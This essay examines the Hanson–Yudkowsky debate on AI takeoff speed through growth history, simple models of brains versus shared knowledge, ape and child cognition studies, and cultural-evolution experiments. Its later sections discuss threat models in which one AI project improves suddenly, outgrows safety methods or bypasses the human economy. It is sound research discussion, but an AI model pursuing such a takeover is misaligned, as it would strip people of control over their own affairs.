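In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, Hanson tried to turn Yudkowsky's account into predictions. He attributed to Yudkowsky the view that some kinds of innovation speed up growth more than others. If so, the largest jumps in growth should have come with new optimization processes, namely natural selection and human culture. Improvements to the way such processes work, such as cells, sex, writing and science, should have brought clearly smaller jumps. Ordinary innovations that merely make others possible should have mattered least.

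Hanson thought the evidence was against this. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record: the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, thread-like bacteria at 3.5 billion, single cells with nuclei at 1.8 billion, probably sex at 1.1 billion, and many-celled animals at 0.6 billion. Perhaps two of the five improved the way natural selection works, and none was a new process of optimization. He added that human culture was not remotely as noticeable. One reader objected that no pottery or particle colliders appear in the fossil record before human culture does, and another that North America's large animals disappeared at roughly the time people arrived. Hanson said that the fossil record was too poor for a close match. His list also shows when new kinds of organism appeared, not how fast anything was growing.

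Hanson had more confidence in his evidence from human history. He argued that the beginnings of humanity, farming and industry each sped up growth by a similar factor, and that Yudkowsky should instead expect the first speedup to be by far the largest. But Hanson's factor for the first humans depends on the doubtful comparison with animal brains. The comparison between farming and industry is sounder, though it cannot show whether the arrival of humans was a bigger event than either.

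Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into his argument, and gave his account of farming. Hanson then asked why anyone should worry that a future change to the protected level would speed up growth, if past changes to it had no particular connection with the times when growth sped up.

Yudkowsky answered more fully in November. He said it had not occurred to him to derive such predictions, because population and output are poor measures of how quickly things are invented. He imagined a new kind of wolf that is 20% better at hunting but uses 10% more energy a day. The new wolves replace the old ones because they catch more of the available prey. But the supply of prey is the same and each wolf needs more of it, so land that fed 100 of the old wolves feeds only about 91 of the new, and someone counting wolves would think evolution had gone backwards.

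He thought human inventions could be misleading in the same way. A better weapon may reduce the population. Companies in a competitive industry may spend millions on machines that cut their costs by 30%, but customers may receive the whole benefit through lower prices. Yudkowsky wanted to measure *optimization velocity*, the speed of the search itself. For natural selection, he suggested timing how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change, but he offered no equivalent for human history. In December he described the growth of knowledge as roughly exponential, then questioned this in a postscript because he wasn't sure humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all the time before.

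Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky could not connect his concepts to the historical record, he needed other data to connect them to. Otherwise, Hanson could not see how he could be so confident. Yudkowsky answered that how closely his concepts had to fit the data depended on the question. He would need a close fit to predict the next doubling time. But nobody needs a precise theory of evolution to know that there won't be fossil rabbits from before the first animals, and he thought it was similarly easy to see that a self-improving AI was unlikely to grow at a gentle pace.

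The wolves show that population is a poor measure of invention, but they are a weaker guide to the human past, because people kept finding ways to increase the food supply instead of only competing for it. Yudkowsky also granted that knowledge turns into power at the end of a long chain of causes, and the dispute is about power. How fast an AI would grow is not obviously an easy question either, since it depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Yudkowsky also used the historical record selectively. Ten days after explaining how little the visible growth in that record could reveal, he cited the "observed history of optimization" as a reason to think a gentle takeoff unlikely.

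Years later, a reader defended Yudkowsky in a LessWrong discussion, *[SEQ RERUN] Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism*, arguing that the deeper a change goes, the longer it takes to affect growth. A new plough raises the harvest within a year. Writing doesn't raise it at first, but it helps people keep what they learn, which eventually leads to better ploughs. This is plausible, and it explains why nobody should expect growth to speed up suddenly when writing appears. But it also makes Yudkowsky's view harder to test, because without an estimate of the delay, almost any later acceleration could be attributed to writing.

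Yudkowsky rejected the "determinism" in Hanson's title. Between the first sexually reproducing animals and the first humans, he wrote, hardly anything changed the way evolution works, yet brains became much more sophisticated. He argued that ordinary innovations can have huge effects, and that changes to the protected level are so rare that most of history must consist of other things. He also admitted that his categories were loose, calling it "a matter of taste" whether cells changed the protected level and having similar trouble with DNA. Hanson agreed that deep innovations may well be bigger on average, as long as other features count too, which is a claim so mild that history could hardly contradict it.

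When they returned to the problem in early December, Hanson argued that new theories are far too easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar things before applying them to the distant future. Yudkowsky asked how an observer living before humans could have followed this advice and still foreseen human intelligence. Hanson conceded that some of these observers might not have had enough evidence.

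The next day Yudkowsky made what is probably his best point about history, that more than one theory can fit the same record. Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, could describe what happens as years go by, what happens as companies spend more and more on research for diminishing returns, or what a certain amount of thinking by human researchers achieves. All of these fit, because nobody has seen what happens to Moore's law when the researchers have different minds, such as a chimpanzee's or one that thinks at the speed of the latest chip. He told Hanson to ask how far the data constrained his own theories, a question that is just as damaging to Yudkowsky's.

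### What a constant brain can reveal

A small model makes the problem clearer. Let B be the quality of people's brains and C the amount of content they share, including their methods and institutions. Suppose that a society's power is

power = B^a × C^b

The exponents determine how much each ingredient matters. If a is 1, doubling the quality of brains doubles power, while if a is 0, doubling it has no effect.

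Suppose that brain quality stays at 1 throughout history while content grows a thousandfold and power grows a hundredfold. Then b must be two-thirds, since 1,000^(2/3) is 100. But a could be anything, because 1 raised to any power is 1.

| Value of a | Power at the start | Power after content grows 1,000-fold | Power if brain quality then doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 200 |
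| 10 | 1 | 100 | 102,400 |

The three rows describe the same history but completely different futures. We can learn something about b from the Holocene if somebody finds a way to measure content, but almost nothing about a.

Hanson's history doesn't show that brains matter little or that better ones would add little, even if brains stayed the same while power grew enormously. A farmer who gets the same rain every year and changes only the fertilizer will find that the harvest depends on the fertilizer, but the rain still matters. Hanson can still conclude that accumulated content can vastly increase power and, if brains really did stay the same, that better brains did not cause the growth of the last ten thousand years.

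Yudkowsky's argument has a matching gap. Human brains produced every plough, law and laboratory, but that doesn't show that better brains would produce far more. The farmer's crops also needed rain every year, and twice as much rain might double the harvest, do nothing or drown it. In the model, power falls to zero without brains for any a above zero. If a were 0.01, doubling the quality of brains would still increase power by only 0.7%.

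Yudkowsky could object that the model treats content as something separate, when brains are what create it. A better brain would then help twice, once by using content well and again by adding to it faster. To allow for this, suppose that

growth rate of content = k × B^d

where k is a constant and d says how strongly better brains speed up discovery. This could make brains enormously important, because a faster growth rate compounds. But with B fixed at 1, content grows at the rate k whatever d is. The objection therefore adds a second number that history cannot reveal. There are reasons to expect d to be high, since a cleverer farmer would choose better experiments, and reasons to expect it to be low, since even a very clever farmer has to wait for the harvest.

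The forecast depends heavily on these unknown numbers. If b is again two-thirds, an AI project with a thousandth of the rest of the world's content has to make up a factor of 100 through the quality of its mind to match the world's power. If a is 1, its mind must be 100 times as good as the human brain. If a is 10, a mind about 1.6 times as good is enough. If a is zero, the project can only catch up by acquiring content.

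Estimating a requires cases where B varies. Yudkowsky suggested one in passing when he wrote that no training can turn an ordinary person into Albert Einstein, and took this to show that minor genetic quirks outweigh all the self-help books of the twentieth century. Comparing Einstein with other physicists of his time is appropriate because they had much the same physics to learn from. But the failure of self-help books mostly shows that the books are weak, and one physicist's discoveries, chosen because they were exceptional, are a poor measure of what a whole society of better brains could do.

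The fossils of early humans are more promising evidence, because brains did change over that period. In *New report*, his announcement of the technical report on self-improving AI, Yudkowsky argued that the growth of our ancestors' brains is evidence that extra brain was bringing increasing returns, presumably because the brain's wiring was improving too. He added that this growth does not directly show how intelligence increases with brain size. These are also returns in evolutionary fitness, meaning surviving offspring. A bigger brain that helped its owner outwit rivals for food or mates would spread even if it added nothing to what the group could do together, much as the new wolves spread while the wolf population fell.

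## Humans compared with chimpanzees

Comparing humans with chimpanzees, unlike comparing humans across the last ten thousand years, involves a large difference in brains. The two lines separated about six million years ago. Human brains have since grown to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the survival of wild chimpanzees now depends on what people do with the forests. Yudkowsky considers this some of the best evidence that improving a mind brings enormous returns. But humans also have language, schools and a huge stock of inherited knowledge. Because the two species differ in both brains and knowledge, the comparison alone can't show which made humans powerful.

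### A small change to an ape's brain

*Surprised by Brains* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes the argument through a dialogue between two observers who have watched the universe since it began but have never seen intelligence. They are discussing apes that have recently started to talk. The Believer predicts that these apes will build on each other's ideas and design complex machines within centuries. The Skeptic objects that brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind. The Skeptic also asks why only these apes should do it, since chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with them and so should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The Skeptic also cites comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is worse at everything.

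The Believer replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more work than the chimpanzee can contribute. When the Skeptic asks why, the Believer can only guess. Perhaps learning compounds during childhood, or slightly better abstract thinking lets a mind search much faster, or a single missing part makes a difference as large as that between walking and flying. The Skeptic wrongly finds this implausible.

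The dialogue is a fair warning against assuming that a new kind of mind will behave like the old ones. But Yudkowsky already knew what humans went on to do when he chose which character would be right, so the dialogue is not evidence that the next new kind of mind will do the same.

At the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky added a biological argument. Sexual reproduction breaks up complicated machinery unless nearly everybody has the genes for it. If a new part of the brain needed ten genes and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten (0.5^10). New machinery therefore has to evolve piece by piece. Yudkowsky thought five million years was too short for major changes, and he called human intelligence "the last layer of icing on the cake". He thought brain scans confirmed this, because chimpanzees have almost exactly the same brain areas as people, and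 the main difference is that some of ours are larger.

Without the small additions that distinguish human brains from theirs, chimpanzees take no part in the economy. They have skills that most people lack, such as fishing for ants with a branch, but they don't outdo us in any science by combining a similar architecture with more relevant content. Yudkowsky compared this to dialing a phone number, where getting 90% of the digits right doesn't connect you to 90% of the person.

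The phone number is an awkward comparison for his purposes, though, because it does nothing until it is complete, and extra digits don't improve it after that. If human intelligence is like this, the gap between chimpanzees and people shows that a mind can fall just short of something important, but not that a mind beyond ours would gain as much again.

Yudkowsky had a separate reason to expect further gains. He wrote in 2008 that if a smaller change to a chimpanzee had been enough to produce a technological civilization, we would be having this conversation at that lower level of intelligence. Humans are therefore probably close to the least intelligent species that could have built one. He is probably right that we are far below any upper limit. But his argument assumes that civilization appeared soon after brains became good enough, and people with brains of about the modern size lived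 for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. An unfavorable climate may explain some of the delay, as may the slow accumulation of knowledge, which Hanson emphasizes.

The change was also large in at least one respect, brain size. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that a chimpanzee's brain has a quarter of the volume of a human's, and that four chimpanzees together still don't equal one person. If size made most of the difference, the nearest equivalent in AI is more computing power, which any team with enough money can buy.

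### Hanson's reply

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson argued that culture could have given humans their lead over chimpanzees without a large difference in architecture. Language let people pass on knowledge more precisely, and free hands and wider ranges gave them more uses for it. In his view, culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, which chimpanzees never had.

Hanson also tried to explain why humans left the other apes so far behind, while latecomers to farming and industry still did well. At the debate, he estimated that about half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over land and half from neighbors who copied them and interbred with them. Chimpanzees could neither copy humans nor do much that complemented human work. In an earlier comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue, Hanson had argued that useful genes rarely cross between species, so an improvement to the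 brain could spread only as its owners multiplied, whereas people can imitate a better tool as soon as they see one. He asked what would make it as hard for improvements to spread between AI developers as between species.

Yudkowsky answered that humans could not use an AI's improvements. Nobody can install a better cortical algorithm or faster neurons in a human head, so people would be left out even if AIs traded such improvements with one another. Hanson replied that he was still waiting for an argument about why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to the others. They were answering different questions, and both may be right. If so, AIs would pull ahead of humans as a group, without any one of them getting far ahead of the rest.

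Another reason chimpanzees are absent from the economy, Hanson argued, is that nobody has domesticated them. People have domesticated only a tiny fraction of animal species, and most of the rest refuse orders they are clever enough to understand. He said at the debate that a chimpanzee might do a simple job for a couple of hours, then go crazy the following week and smash everything. Yudkowsky asked whether tame chimpanzees would make good scientists, and Hanson replied that plenty of roles in a laboratory don't require much intelligence. Yudkowsky then asked whether they could be innovators, and Hanson gave no real answer.

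Domestication explains why chimpanzees don't work in warehouses, but it doesn't explain why they have added nothing to physics. The best test is an ape that does cooperate with people, such as Kanzi, whom Yudkowsky cited. Yudkowsky called him a chimpanzee, but he was a bonobo, a species just as closely related to us. As an infant, Kanzi learned to communicate with people by watching researchers try to teach the female who was raising him. He grew up among humans and learned far more than wild apes do, which suggests that some of the usual gap between apes and humans comes from upbringing. A single ape is a small sample, but Kanzi had much of the human environment that other apes lack and still achieved far less than an ordinary child does in it.

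Hanson observed that people of low IQ can't function at the top levels of society either, and nobody has shown that they lack a special piece of mental architecture. So failing at science doesn't prove that a mind lacks such a piece. But the example also supports Yudkowsky's view, because it suggests that differences in general ability matter a lot even between people with the same architecture and access to much the same culture.

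### How fidelity multiplies knowledge

A simple model makes Hanson's threshold easier to judge. *Transmission fidelity* is the share of existing knowledge that survives each passing from teacher to learner. Suppose that each generation keeps a share f of what the previous one knew and adds n new pieces of knowledge:

knowledge in the next generation = f × knowledge now + n

The stock stops growing when people forget as much as they add, so that (1 − f) × stock = n. It therefore settles at

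stock = n / (1 − f)

| Share kept (f) | Stock settles at | Generations to get halfway there from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2n | 1 |
| 0.90 | 10n | about 7 |
| 0.99 | 100n | about 69 |
| 0.999 | 1,000n | about 693 |

A group that invents one skill per generation ends up with ten skills if f is 0.90 and a hundred if f is 0.99, without anyone becoming more inventive. Although f rises by only 10%, the total grows tenfold because the share of skills that people forget falls from 10% to 1%. Inventing ten times as many skills per generation would have the same result.

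The formula produces a steep curve but no real threshold. A threshold appears if people also make new discoveries by building on old ones, so that each generation adds n plus a share g of the existing stock. The stock then settles only if f + g is less than 1, and near that limit a small difference in retention has a large effect. With g at 0.02, the knowledge of a group that keeps 97% of its stock levels off at 100n, while that of an equally inventive group that keeps 99% never levels off and eventually grows by about 1% per generation.

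Hanson can claim this result because the better group owes its power to the knowledge it has inherited and built up, and its members are no better at inventing things. The model also gives some support to his view that the threshold was a one-time event. Fidelity can't rise above 1, so once people forget almost nothing, they gain little more by forgetting less.

Yudkowsky can claim this as support because fidelity, f, depends on the brain. If a slight change to an ape's brain raised f from 0.97 to 0.99, it produced civilization, which is the kind of return on better design he has in mind. Once f is close to 1, the long-run growth rate is close to g, so further acceleration has to come from faster discovery. A better mind could speed up discovery, but Hanson would reply that more people and better institutions could too, and they seem to have done so during the Holocene without any change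 in the brain.

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, studied a more detailed version. Their simulated group starts with two of ten possible simple traits. At each of 5,000 steps, it invents another of the ten, combines two traits it has, modifies one, or loses one. Culture became cumulative only when losses made up no more than 50% of steps, with a large jump as that share fell from 50% to 40%. The loss rate explained 75% of the variation in how rich the cultures became. Combination explained 30% on its own, and inventing simple traits had no significant effect.

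The threshold at one half follows from the simulation's design. Every step adds or removes a trait, so a group that loses traits more than half the time must end up with fewer on average. Loss still mattered most when the rates could vary separately. But the simulation doesn't allow anyone to invent something complex from scratch, so it could not have shown that brilliant inventors matter. Lewis and Laland also noted that nobody had measured typical transmission fidelity in any species. Humans probably have a higher f than chimpanzees, but there were no measured values to put into the model.

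Treating f as fixed is also too simple. In *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Mesoudi (2011) argued that the more a society knows, the longer each generation must spend learning it. In his models, this eventually halts the growth of knowledge. Specialization postpones the problem because nobody has to learn everything. An AI that can copy another's memory might avoid much of the problem.

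### Brains and culture together

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the brain a large role in his theory, although writers who doubt that raw intelligence explains human success often cite him. Hanson also builds on his work. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018), which Henrich co-wrote, presents a model in which bigger brains have drawbacks but can hold more useful knowledge. The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals who know nothing and learn only by themselves. Over time they can evolve bigger brains, a greater tendency to learn from others, and longer childhoods in which to do so.

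Under a narrow set of conditions, bigger brains and accumulated culture reinforce each other. As useful knowledge accumulates, a brain that can store more of it becomes more useful, and bigger brains then accumulate more knowledge. This requires individuals to learn from others with high accuracy, relative to what they can work out alone, and to have plenty of knowledgeable people to learn from. If that accuracy drops, brains shrink again.

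This offers another explanation for the growth of our ancestors' brains, which Yudkowsky took as evidence of increasing returns. In the Muthukrishna model, a larger brain is useful because there is more to learn, so the same brain would be much less useful to an ape with nobody to learn from. The model can't prove that this happened. But if it is roughly right, the contributions of brains and culture to human power can't be neatly separated, because the effect of each depends on the other.

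### Children and apes on the same tests

Young children are a useful comparison because they have human brains but have absorbed relatively little human knowledge. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. The children should have done better than the apes on all kinds of tasks if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly on the social tasks if humans evolved special skills for learning from others.

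| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The results mostly fit the idea that humans have special social skills, and the gap in learning from a demonstration is striking. This is good evidence for Hanson's view that humans are unusually good at learning from other people. It also means that part of the human advantage comes from the mind's evolved design, since the children had not yet been to school.

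Herrmann and colleagues noted that children also did better on the physical tasks that required them to work out a cause before acting, so humans might have a broader special ability to understand hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. That would be much closer to Yudkowsky's raw intelligence. The social tasks involved human experimenters, but the researchers found no sign in earlier studies that this made a significant difference.

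The equal scores on physical tasks are easy to overrate because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children still had most of their development ahead of them. The researchers expected the children's later gains to come largely from learning from others, but brains also mature, and a test at one age can't separate the effects of learning from those of brain maturation.

Later tests add to the doubt. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, which performed about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found much the same for ravens, whose brains weigh about 15 grams. It seems more likely that the tasks miss much of what a large brain can do than that apes are no cleverer than monkeys and ravens. If so, a tie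 between children and chimpanzees is weak evidence that their general intelligence is equal.

Dogs are a problem for Hanson's point about domestication because they are very tame but haven't built up a culture either. Herrmann and colleagues cited studies in which dogs did worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, presumably because people have bred them to live in human company.

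### The three-stage puzzle box

A single test can't show whether knowledge accumulates. Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, therefore built a puzzle box that groups could solve in three stages, with a better reward at each. Pushing a door aside released a piece of carrot for the animals or a small sticker for the children. Pressing a button let the door slide further, and turning a dial let it slide further still, releasing a grape or the best sticker.

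Of 33 chimpanzees in four groups, one reached the third stage in 30 hours and four others reached the second. Adding a trained demonstrator to each of four more groups didn't help much. No capuchin monkey reached the third stage in 53 hours. Of the 35 children, aged three and four, 15 solved the whole box, though they had only two and a half hours in their groups.

The children also treated the box as a joint activity. On 23 occasions a child instructed another, for example by saying which button to push, and on 215 occasions a child gave another a reward they had won. The animals did neither. All 15 children who finished had received instruction or gifts, or had mostly copied what they saw others do, while none of the 11 children without such support finished. Dean and colleagues attributed the children's success to teaching, imitation and generosity. They found no evidence that food theft,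 or dominant animals hogging the box, had held the chimpanzees back.

But they never tested children alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, for up to 20 minutes each. Nine solved all three stages with no one to copy, compared with 15 in groups, but the difference could be due to chance. Being in a group more clearly helped children get started, since 19 of the lone children failed the first stage, compared with eight of those in groups.

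The new result undermines the puzzle box as a model of cumulative culture in the strict sense, because a child can reach the final solution alone. It also favors Yudkowsky more than the original experiment did. About a quarter of the children solved the box alone in 20 minutes, while only one of 33 chimpanzees solved it in 30 hours of group sessions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because preschoolers have probably used buttons and dials before, and an adult had told them there were stickers to win. Still, nobody was teaching the children, so it is hard to attribute the whole difference to teaching.

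Chimpanzees may also be better at learning from each other than the puzzle box experiment suggested. For *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues gave two groups in a Zambian sanctuary a kind of vending machine. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open while putting the ball in, and push it shut. In three months, none of the 66 chimpanzees worked this out. The researchers then trained one female in each group, and 14 others learned the skill after watching.

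This is evidence against the claim that apes can't copy a skill they are unable to invent. But the copying was unreliable. Every successful learner had watched at least nine times, and one chimpanzee saw 406 successes without learning the skill. The experiment also covered only one round of learning, so it didn't test whether any chimpanzee would improve the method and pass it on. In another study at the same sanctuary, *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make...*, four chimpanzees failed to learn to make and use sharp stone tools from human demonstrations.

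In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the chimpanzee researcher Victoria Horner said that chimpanzees can imitate and help each other, and may even teach a little, but take longer to do so. She doubted that they completely lack cumulative culture. This fits the fidelity model well, since a species can have every ingredient of culture and still forget too quickly for much to build up. Her comments don't settle how much of the difference in fidelity comes from humans' special social skills and how much from their quicker understanding of what they see.

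### The same argument in later AI debates

Much of the later debate about AI takeoff concerns whether a jump like the human one could happen again. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", Paul Christiano argued that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technological ability. Natural selection favors traits that help individuals leave offspring now, and being good at science, or at passing knowledge to distant generations, did little for an individual ape. When selection began to favor such abilities, many easy improvements were available, so progress looked sudden. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful, so Christiano expected that before each powerful AI arrived, a somewhat worse version would already have changed the world.

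This is a good reason not to infer a rate of AI progress from the evolutionary record. It is less reassuring about sudden jumps in ability, because developers also train AI on substitutes for what they want, such as predicting text or scoring well on tests. An ability that this training neglects could improve abruptly once someone trains for it directly. But companies search hard for neglected abilities that would make money, whereas evolution has no foresight.

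In a written conversation with Yudkowsky in late 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said he had once found the argument from human evolution fairly compelling. He changed his mind after studying the details, because he thought the human jump came partly from a sharp cultural shift that would not occur when people train AIs. Yudkowsky answered that AIs would have other advantages. Nobody can enlarge a human brain at will or join several together, but it might be possible to simply run more and more of an AI. Ngo objected that it was difficult to make neural networks use more computing power while they ran. That objection is weaker now, since developers routinely get better answers by letting a model reason for longer.

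Yudkowsky accepted that human history contained a threshold, which might have been culture or communication. But he thought that people expect AI to develop smoothly only because they don't yet know its history, and that it would turn out to have some odd thresholds too. This is reasonable, but most thresholds are minor, and a general expectation of surprises gives no reason to think that one of them will let a single project overtake the world.

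Ngo's more specific reason for expecting few sharp effects was that people will do whatever AI can't. If an AI can do nine of a job's ten steps, a person can do the tenth, so the AI becomes useful well before it can do the whole job. Early humans had nobody to fill their gaps, and he suggested that our rise would have been more gradual if there had been another intelligent species to learn from. Yudkowsky partly agreed, and said this was why he expected little effect on economic output before AI was powerful enough to bypass the human economy entirely. Human help smooths progress only while the AI needs it, so an AI that could do the tenth step itself, as fast as the other nine, might still improve very suddenly.

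In 2023 Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, developed the point about culture in "Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn". (The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow the methods that keep it safe.) Pope argued that an animal does most of its learning during its own life and that nearly all of it is lost at death, because evolution passes on only genes, which change very slowly. Culture let humans keep what each generation had learned, so knowledge suddenly began to accumulate. According to Pope, AI training has no similar loss to fix, because it stores what the system learns directly in the system from the start, and much of the training material is already human culture.

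Under the fidelity model, an AI starts with a large stock of knowledge and can copy its own files almost perfectly, so it can't repeat the human jump from poor fidelity to good. Pope's argument is strong here, but it is mainly about training. A discovery that a model makes in use can still be lost when the task ends unless someone saves it or trains a later model on it. If developers found a much better way to keep such discoveries and combine them across millions of copies, the gain might resemble the one humans got from culture.

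Steven Byrnes, who also wrote *Foom & Doom 1*, replied to this line of argument in a January 2025 review of the debate. He thought the more relevant comparison was with what humans did after their brains had evolved. Over tens of thousands of years, people invented farming, mathematics and rockets without a more advanced civilization to teach them. They came up with ideas, recognized the good ones and built on them. An AI that could do the same, he argued, would keep improving after it had learned everything humans know, so later models would not be limited by human culture just because current ones learn from it.

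Byrnes is right that human history proves this kind of open-ended learning is possible. But that learning took a great many people in thousands of separate communities, and almost all of them relied on others for nearly everything they knew. One project would have to reproduce that process with copies of its own AI faster than the rest of the world could with other AIs.

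## Human groups with similar brains and different shared knowledge

Groups of people differ far less in their brains than people and chimpanzees do. When a group that knows more, or has more people to learn from, does much better at the same task, knowledge is the more likely cause. Researchers can also assign people to groups at random, which roughly evens out differences in talent. In the earlier model's terms, these comparisons vary content while keeping brain quality almost constant, so they can show how much content helps people.

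### Larger groups in the laboratory

*Bigger groups mean complex cultures* (Yong, 2013) describes two experiments that tested whether larger groups are better at keeping and improving what they know. In one, Maxime Derex and three colleagues put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and showed them how to draw an arrowhead and a fishing net on a computer. The net was harder to draw but could earn more points. Each student then had 15 attempts and chose which tool to draw each time. Between attempts, the students could see the scores of everyone in their group and study how one of the others had made a design.

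By the end, larger groups were more likely to be making both nets and arrowheads. Their nets were still as good as the one in the demonstration, and their arrowheads were better. Groups of 8 and 16 did about equally well, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, so the benefit may level off. Joseph Henrich, who was not involved in the experiment, told the magazine that "it's better to be social than smart". But Derex's team varied only group size, not the students' intelligence, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

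Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalyzed the data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. The answer can depend on whether one looks at whole groups or their members. If each student had a 20% chance of still making nets at the end, regardless of group size, 36% of pairs and 97% of groups of 16 would still have at least one netmaker. Real societies benefit from size in the same way, because a craft survives as long as somebody practices it, but this advantage doesn't require anyone in the larger group to learn better.

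In the other experiment, Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues passed skills down a series of laboratory "generations". *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture in animals, humans and machines* describes the design, in which some chains had one newcomer at a time learning from one predecessor, while others had five newcomers who could learn from five. The first task was to use an image-editing program. Over ten generations, skill rose steadily in the chains with five teachers but did not improve in those with one. The second task, tying knots, started with trained experts, and skill declined faster in the chains with only one teacher.

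Kempe and Mesoudi found a similar effect in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, in which 80 people worked on a jigsaw puzzle. Performance improved along chains of participants when each person could see three earlier attempts, but not when they could see only one.

*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* found the opposite with paper planes. Planes flew further over the generations when each person had one earlier maker to copy, but not when they had two or four. People with more makers to copy had access to better planes, but they may have had too much to remember to pick out what made the planes good. Even with one maker to copy, planes improved no more than those of people working alone. Having more makers to copy therefore helps only if learners can tell which parts of a design are worth copying, and that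 takes some ability.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* discusses a later experiment by Derex, Robert Boyd and two others. French students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-meter track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Weights close to the axle let the wheel spin up more easily, and a well-placed imbalance gives it a better start. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds.

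The wheels' average speed rose from 123.6 meters an hour at the end of the first person's turn to 145.7 at the end of the fifth's. The maximum was about 154, so the chains achieved roughly 70% of the possible gain. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The average score was 4.6 out of 10 for the first person and 4.5 for the fifth, so the students' understanding had not improved.

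In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. These chains did no better, and the theories narrowed what people tried. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both principles. Those who inherited a theory about one principle understood that principle better but the other worse.

These results support Hanson's view that good technology can build up from small improvements that nobody fully understands. They are less informative about whether culture was necessary, because nobody had 25 attempts alone, so the experiment can't show that five people in a row did better than one persistent person would have. The problem was also small, with 12 positions for each weight and 20,736 possible wheels, and moving one weight at a time usually reveals whether a change helps.

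That method becomes much less reliable when the parts of a design depend heavily on each other. If a tool has ten features that work independently, with 12 options for each, someone can find the best version in about 120 trials by testing each option separately. But if any change can alter the effect of all the others, there are about 62 billion combinations to consider, and understanding how the parts interact becomes a huge advantage. The wheel experiment is therefore a good model of progress for modular content, but not for a design as entangled as Hanson believes the mind to be.

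The psychologists François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud argue that researchers have underrated *technical reasoning*, the ability to work out what physical objects can do, such as whether a stone is hard and sharp enough to cut a hide. They think that people who copy a technique also have to make sense of it, and that technology accumulates more because of this reasoning than because of any special talent for social learning. In 2021 Osiurak and several colleagues partly repeated the wheel experiment, and this time understanding rose along with speed. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology* mentions both results and describes the role of understanding as still debated.

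Even in the original experiment, the students did not move the weights at random. The anthropologist Olivier Morin pointed out to Scientific American that they avoided changes that would have made both the start and the spin worse. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* objects that they had also learned some physics at school. That may have helped, though students with a background in physics or engineering scored no higher on the test of understanding. But *Response*, a reply to Osiurak's group, argues that technical reasoning may not be enough for many complex tools, whose workings are not visible and which people have to remember how to use.

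Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, came closer to separating the effects of reasoning and culture by comparing people with simple computer programs that could learn but not reason as people do. Human reasoning was important for producing innovations. But groups made more complex virtual objects than any isolated person could in the same time, and they did best when they were large and only partly connected, presumably because separate subgroups explored different ideas before sharing them. These results imply an advantage both for a project with better reasoners and for a world with many partly independent projects.

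### Stranded explorers

Laboratory tasks last an hour or two, but the knowledge that keeps people alive in a desert or the Arctic took many generations to build up. In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich therefore turns to explorers who ran out of supplies. According to *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2016), the book's thesis is that people dominate so many habitats because of the products of cumulative culture, not because individuals are smart.

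In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King were starving at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers then gathered and ground nardoo themselves, ate large amounts of it, and kept getting weaker. Badly prepared nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers had not learned how the Yandruwandha prepared it. Burke and Wills died, while King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

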